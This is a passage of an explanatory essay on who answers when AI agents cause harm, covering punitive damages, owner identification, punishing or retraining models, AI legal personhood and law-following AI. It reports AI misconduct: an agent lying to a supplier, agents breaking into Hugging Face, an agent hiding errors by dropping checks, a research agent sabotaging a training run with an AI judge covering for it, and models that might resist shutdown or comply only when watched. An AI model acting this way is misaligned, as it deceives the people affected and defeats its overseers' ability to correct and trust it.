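Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. Each American reactor operator must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, all operators must pay into a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. This gives every operator a reason to care about its competitors' safety. But even for an industry with decades of records, private cover falls far short of a $50 billion loss.

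Gabriel Weil has proposed that when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a disaster, courts should add punitive damages for the risk of that disaster. Companies would then pay for the risk of catastrophes whose full damages they could never afford. Suppose a laboratory's model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe whose damages exceed what the laboratory could pay by $45 billion. The model also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a $20 million accident, and one precaution would halve both chances. The expected value of the damages the laboratory could not pay is 1 per cent of $45 billion, or $450 million. To collect that sum on average from an accident with a 10 per cent chance of happening, the court would have to add $4.5 billion to the damages for the accident.

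The precaution would now save the laboratory about $226 million on smaller accidents and $25 million on the catastrophe. This equals what it saves society, so the laboratory would buy it.

A major advantage of the proposal is that the company pays while it still exists. But it works only if small accidents and catastrophes have similar causes. A judge would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. American law would have to change too, because courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that they should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, whereas in this example they are 225 times as large.

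A regulator could avoid much of this by ordering the laboratory to take the $100 million precaution, if the regulator knew that the precaution existed and worked. The laboratory is more likely to know that, which is the usual argument for relying on liability. But when a company could not pay for a harm, liability gives it little reason to act on what it knows.

### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

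The scheme from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether somebody can answer for them. It classes New York's chatbot as a Pomeranian. Farrar explains that the model is medieval English law, which treated most dogs as safe and controlled dangerous dogs through their owners. The law tolerated foxes, which had no owner and did limited damage, while people set out to eliminate wolves. Jordi Weinstock, one of the three researchers, gives modern examples in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

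| | Somebody can answer for it | Nobody can answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: the agent that attacked Shambaugh; an open model that thousands of people have modified |
| **More dangerous** | Pit bull: military AI; a program that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: an agent with no clear owner that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet |

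Under this scheme, liability rules suit only the systems in the first column, which have owners. Ordinary claims are enough for a Pomeranian. A pit bull's owner needs closer regulation and might reasonably face strict liability and compulsory insurance. Neither measure helps against a fox or a wolf, because there is nobody to sue or insure.

But the scheme treats having a responsible owner and being under human control as one property, though an agent can have either without the other. Weinstock defines an agent's "domesticity" as its relationship to a responsible party or how far people can control it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had lost control of them, and Farrar presents the attack as one version of the wolf scenario. Yet people soon knew the agents were OpenAI's, and OpenAI can be found and can pay damages. The agent that attacked Shambaugh may have fully obeyed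 an owner whom he could not identify. If a court excused OpenAI because it had lost control of its agents, it would repeat the Roman rule that let the former owner of an escaped bear avoid paying.

Weinstock expects some agents to end up like wolves, with nobody in charge of them. Agents might create further agents, thousands of layers deep, until nobody could trace the last one to a person. Others might keep running after their owners had forgotten them. Weinstock adds that only the supply of computing power and hardware limits their number. Every agent has to run on a computer that somebody owns, so there is still someone to approach, and a cloud company can switch an agent off without knowing who started it. This would prevent further harm, but it would not compensate the person whose wallet the agent had emptied.

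Weinstock also suggests requiring AI agents to carry identification of their owners, much as a dog wears a collar. A bank's website could refuse entry to any agent without it, and a shop could let such agents look at goods but not buy them. Nobody would have to catch owners who did not comply, because their agents would be of little use to them. The identification would have to be difficult to forge, and it should also include proof of insurance, because otherwise a victim might trace the agent only to a company with no assets.

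Some agents would still do harm in places that do not check for collars. When nobody can trace a hit-and-run driver in Britain, motor insurers jointly fund compensation for the victim. A levy on companies that sell AI models could compensate the victims of untraceable agents in the same way, but the companies would be paying for owners who never have to explain themselves or change what they do.

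## Holding the AI system itself to account

When an AI agent harms someone and nobody can find its owner, the agent is the only party left to accuse. Some scholars would hold AI systems to account even when the owner is known, because the system, not a person, chose the harmful act. Holding a system to account could mean punishing it, correcting it or shutting it down, making it pay from its own assets, or placing it under legal duties.

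### Punishing a machine

Sparrow thought nobody could punish an autonomous weapon, because it cannot suffer. Prison hurts people because they want to be somewhere else, but as far as anyone knows, a model doesn't mind when an engineer halts it halfway through a task. Future systems may be different. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems will have some "inner experience" within a decade. But the ability to suffer would not be enough to make punishing them fair, just as it is not enough for toddlers.

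*Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023) argues against punishing machines on grounds that do not depend on suffering. It relies on the theory that a state may imprison wrongdoers because, by violating other people's rights, they have forfeited some of their own. On this view, anyone who has a right to act freely also has a duty to respect that right in others. A machine cannot recognise that duty, so it never had the right and has nothing to forfeit. It acts on freedom lent to it by the user whose goals it pursues, and that user must answer for what it does.

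In the bakery's case, the café chain would have to answer for its purchasing agent's lie. The theory gives a good reason for the chain to explain itself and pay. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke also want to place blame on users. The theory is less convincing here, because lending an agent one's freedom does not make its conduct easier to foresee.

The philosopher Daniel Tigard argues that a machine could bear the consequences of its behaviour without suffering as people do, by learning from its mistakes through reinforcement. Turing's "punishment" signal worked this way. But a developer would send the same signal to a model that had merely put a postcode in the wrong place, so the signal corrects the model without implying that it did anything morally wrong.

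AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) compares AI systems to companies, which courts fine even though they also feel nothing. But it concedes that fines deter companies through the people in them, who fear prison, lawsuits and angry shareholders. Fining a model would not work this way, because there are no people inside it to deter.

The legal scholar Christina Mulligan defended "revenge against robots" in 2018 on different grounds, arguing that it could give victims psychological satisfaction. Someone injured by a robot might feel better after smashing it, but someone harmed by a language model running as thousands of copies would have nothing to smash. Victims who get revenge may also stop asking who sold the robot.

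### Changing the system directly

In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, the blogger Andy Masley disputes a line from an old IBM slide, often shared online, that "a computer can never be held accountable". He argues that social punishment is only a clumsy way to improve behaviour, and that people can skip it with computers because engineers can record everything a system does, rewrite it, or replace every copy at once. If a few of a company's 20 million human advisers encouraged customers' delusions, the company could not kill all 20 million and install better ones, but it can do something close to that with chatbots.

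Masley's other example is Waymo, one of whose driverless taxis ran over a cat in San Francisco. He estimates that human drivers run over 75 to 150 times as many animals per mile as Waymo cars do. Many of those drivers leave before anyone reads their number plate, whereas a Waymo car has the company's name painted on it.

This is a strong argument that an AI system can be easier to watch and improve than a person. But the name painted on the car makes Waymo accountable rather than the car itself. Someone at the company has to notice the fault, want to fix it and know how. Google could have corrected its AI's false statements about the doctor in Aachen, but it told him it would take no action. Accountability also includes an explanation from the actor, which correction doesn't provide. Engineers could train away a model's habit of inventing quotes without learning why it lied to the bakery.

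Masley compares retraining to neurosurgery that permanently fixes a bad driver. Developers cannot yet retrain models that precisely. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had largely stopped lying to suppliers in Andon Labs' simulations, but Fable 5 then lied to them again. Developers also cannot correct copies of an open-weight model that strangers have already downloaded.

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) raises a different difficulty, which is that an AI agent has nothing to lose if its errors are discovered. One example from DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, is an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could get the program to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping the check that revealed the problem. Either change would complete the task but hide a scientific error. A human scientist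 might be tempted too, but she knows that the shortcut could damage her career. The agent may predict that someone will discover the error, but it has no career to damage.

DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry. When an agent causes harm, its developer may retrain it and its deployer may pay damages. These consequences affect the people and software involved only after the agent has made its decision, and fear of them did not restrain the agent as it acted.

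Masley could reply that training also works in advance, since a model with a settled tendency to report errors will not drop the check, even without fear. DeBardeleben accepts that training improves behaviour and that many AI systems will outperform many people. The difference between training and fear matters most in situations the training did not cover. A scientist who was never warned about a particular shortcut can still work out that she would be in trouble for taking it, and that may stop her. A model in the same position has only the tendencies its training happened to produce. But fear is also unreliable, since it does little to stop people who expect to get away with something.

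Developers could try to give models something to lose, such as a reputation or continued operation. DeBardeleben warns that such a model might resist being shut down, or hide its defects to keep its authority. He would rather build restraint into the surrounding system, where one model proposes a change and a separate reviewer with different information examines it. Sensitive changes wait for approval, the agent works in a confined environment, and an auditor later checks whether its powers have grown.

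A second model is not always an independent check on the first. DeBardeleben cites a simulated case from Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it objected to. An AI judge read the record and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection.

In practice, the developer has to answer for correcting the model, because usually nobody else can. The deployer has to answer for what the agent was able to do before anyone corrected it. DeBardeleben calls the model a component of the deployment and thinks it is misleading to talk about it after an accident as though it had been a member of staff.

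### Making the system pay

Neither punishment nor correction compensates the bakery. An AI system would need its own money to do that, and to own money it would need legal personality, the capacity to have rights and duties in its own name. Companies have legal personality, so they can own buildings, sign contracts and be taken to court. If a company fails, its shareholders normally lose only what they invested. Legislators can decide which rights and duties legal personality includes. Companies cannot vote, for example. New Zealand has also given legal personality to a river, with human guardians to speak for it.

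In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several options for dealing with damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance and eventually making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Commission never proposed electronic personhood. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said there was no need to give AI systems legal personality.

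In a 2017 paper, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant set out the main objection to making AI systems legal persons. They accepted that legislators could do so, but thought it would be a mistake because people could use the artificial person to shield themselves from liability. Someone could have it carry out a risky activity and leave it without enough money to pay for the harm.

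Suppose the bakery wins $90,000 in court, and the purchasing agent has $5,000 in an account of its own.

| Legal arrangement | Paid from the agent's account | Paid by the café chain | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is not a person; chain is liable | $0 | $90,000 | $0 |
| Agent is a person and alone is liable | $5,000 | $0 | $85,000 |
| Agent is a person; chain guarantees its debts | $5,000 | $85,000 | $0 |
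| Agent is a person; chain had to give it $100,000 before using it | $90,000 | $0 | $0 |

The chain supplies the money in every row, because the agent has only what the chain lets it keep. Giving the agent legal personality therefore changes how much the chain can lose. With a guarantee or a large enough deposit, the bakery has the same protection it would have if the chain itself were liable.

Something like this happened to the creditors of the International Tin Council, a body with legal personality that governments had set up to support the price of tin. The Council ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989 the House of Lords held that the member states were not liable for its debts. The states eventually settled, paying part of what the creditors had claimed.

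### The case for some form of personality

In 2021, the philosopher Christian List drew a more favourable comparison between AI systems and companies. He argued that a company can be an agent in its own right, with goals and judgements that may differ from those of any one member, and that an AI system can be an agent in a similar way. He considered an agent fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. He tentatively suggested that an AI system that met these conditions might qualify for responsibility, limited rights and legal personality.

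Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke count List among those who would close the responsibility gap by holding machines responsible. They object that no present or foreseeable system is a genuine moral agent, and that his solution therefore does nothing about today's gaps. Current models can discuss a moral choice fluently, which makes the condition about judgement seem closer to being met than it did in 2023. However, the PocketOS agent broke rules that it was able to list afterwards.

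List's practical proposal does not depend on settling this. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if their developers have built them to act as moral agents, or if somebody has agreed beforehand to accept liability. For now the second option is the realistic one, and whoever accepts the liability is accountable.

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, are concerned that advanced AI systems may have goals that conflict with ours. They argue that if such a system has no legal rights, it has nothing to lose by fighting, and people who expect it to fight have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein would let these systems own property, make contracts and sue those who wrong them, so that both sides gain more from trade than from conflict.

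Suppose each side scores 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it scores 4 and its victim scores 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If trade raises each side's score for mutual peace from 3 to 5, a side that expects peace does better by keeping it. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

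If an AI system could own property, a court could also take that property away. AI Frontiers suggests that a judge could bar a lawbreaking AI system from computing power, which it would need for almost any goal, whether or not it could feel fear. This answers DeBardeleben better than a fine on the developer does, because the threat would affect the system's own choice. But his warning still applies, because a system that valued its computing power would have a reason to hide its offences from the judge.

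AI Frontiers lists other dangers. A capable system might use property and contracts to accumulate great wealth, and a company could create any number of artificial persons by copying one. Copying also makes debts hard to collect. If an agent that owes $90,000 runs as 400 copies, a court has to decide whether the copies are one debtor and whether a copy made later owes anything.

Salib and Goldstein's argument concerns systems that pursue lasting goals of their own. The café chain's agent was pursuing the chain's goal, so letting the agent own property would protect the chain from liability and do nothing for the bakery. Even a developer who released an independent system would still have to answer for releasing it. Otherwise developers could escape liability by making their models more independent.

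In 2025 the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, discussed whether AI systems should have legal personality but made no recommendation either way. It said personality could fill gaps in liability, give AI systems a reason to be safe, and encourage innovation by separating developers from liability. Its reasons against included the risk that AI systems could become "liability shields", so it treated separating developers from liability as both a benefit and a danger. The Commission thought an AI person might have to register as a company does, naming the people with significant control over it. Such a register would be useful even without personality, because victims could look up whom to sue. The Commission thought it unclear whether any existing system was advanced enough to qualify for personality.

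### American states that rule it out

Several American states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed the first law in 2022, declaring that AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects shall not have personhood. According to AI Frontiers, the public debate was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights, and AI was almost an afterthought. North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023 (Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023)). Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, has challenged it in court, and the case was still pending in June 2026. In April 2026, Tennessee excluded AI, software and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person" in its code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

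Legislators have introduced similar bills in twelve states. Oklahoma's passed the House by 94 votes to 2 and then stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order for states* (2026). Ohio's House Bill 469 would also declare that no AI system is conscious and bar anyone from marrying one. *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported in November that the state was unlikely to pass any AI rules before its legislators' December deadline.

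Many sponsors of these bills want to protect human accountability. Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) describes the aim of the Ohio bill as outlawing the defence "it wasn’t me, the AI did it". The Oklahoma sponsor likewise said his bill would stop people from using AI to avoid accountability (Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026)).

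A ban on AI personhood prevents a judge from making the agent the only defendant. But no American court treats AI systems as persons anyway, and a ban does not settle which company or person must pay. California's AB 316 directly bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, and takes no position on what an AI system is. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on the bills, argues that they do not make companies more clearly accountable and may discourage later legislators from working out who should be liable. The Regulatory Review objects that none of the bills has an expiry date, and suggests making legislators vote again after ten years. That would keep the protection against liability shields in place for now and put very little burden on the states.

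### Duties without rights

An AI system could have legal duties without owning anything. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law treat capable AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties even if they have no rights. Existing law imposes duties on people. A dog cannot break the law, and a company breaks it through its staff. Because an AI agent can read a statute, reason about it and try to comply, O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law should require it to comply, and that developers should build agents that refuse illegal orders.

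They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to whoever they work for and obey the law only when doing so serves that party's interests. Suppose a lie to the bakery would save the café chain $20,000, but there is a one in ten chance that the bakery would find out and the chain would owe $90,000 in damages. The expected cost of lying is $9,000, so a henchman would lie. It would still lie if the damages were doubled, and it could reduce the chance of being caught by deleting the message. As Cullen O'Keefe pointed out in 2022, hiding an offence lowers the expected liability but does not make the act less illegal. A law-following agent would refuse to lie even if the bakery could never find out.

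O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, and do not ask for perfect obedience to every law. They leave open how much legal risk an agent may take when the law is unclear. They think the case for law-following agents is strongest in government work, because officials and the state are often immune from lawsuits and so liability does little to restrain them. A human clerk may refuse an unlawful order to search a journalist's tax records, but a department staffed by obedient AI agents would carry it out.

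Many wrongs, including deceit, depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind, and courts have no settled way to determine what a model knows. Legislators could avoid this problem by basing some duties on conduct. For example, a rule against agents quoting a competitor's price without a supporting document would have covered the lie to the bakery.

An agent may also know a rule and break it, as some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face reportedly did. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues that the legal side of the proposal has precedent in Spanish law, which already recognises entities without legal personality, such as an estate that no heir has yet accepted, which can owe tax. Hernandez Delgado is more worried about the technical side, because a system may seem law-abiding during testing and stop complying when supervision weakens.

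People would still have to answer for a law-following agent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest fines and tort liability for those who develop, deploy or use AI henchmen. In high-stakes work such as government, they would require anyone who wants to deploy an agent to show first that it follows the law. This requirement would give a court or legislature a particular official to question, even where nobody can sue.

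Giving the agent legal duties could also make its deployer easier to sue, because vicarious liability requires the agent to have committed a wrong, and an agent that owes duties can commit one. If the purchasing agent had a legal duty not to deceive suppliers, a court that treated it like an employee could hold the café chain liable for the agent's lie.
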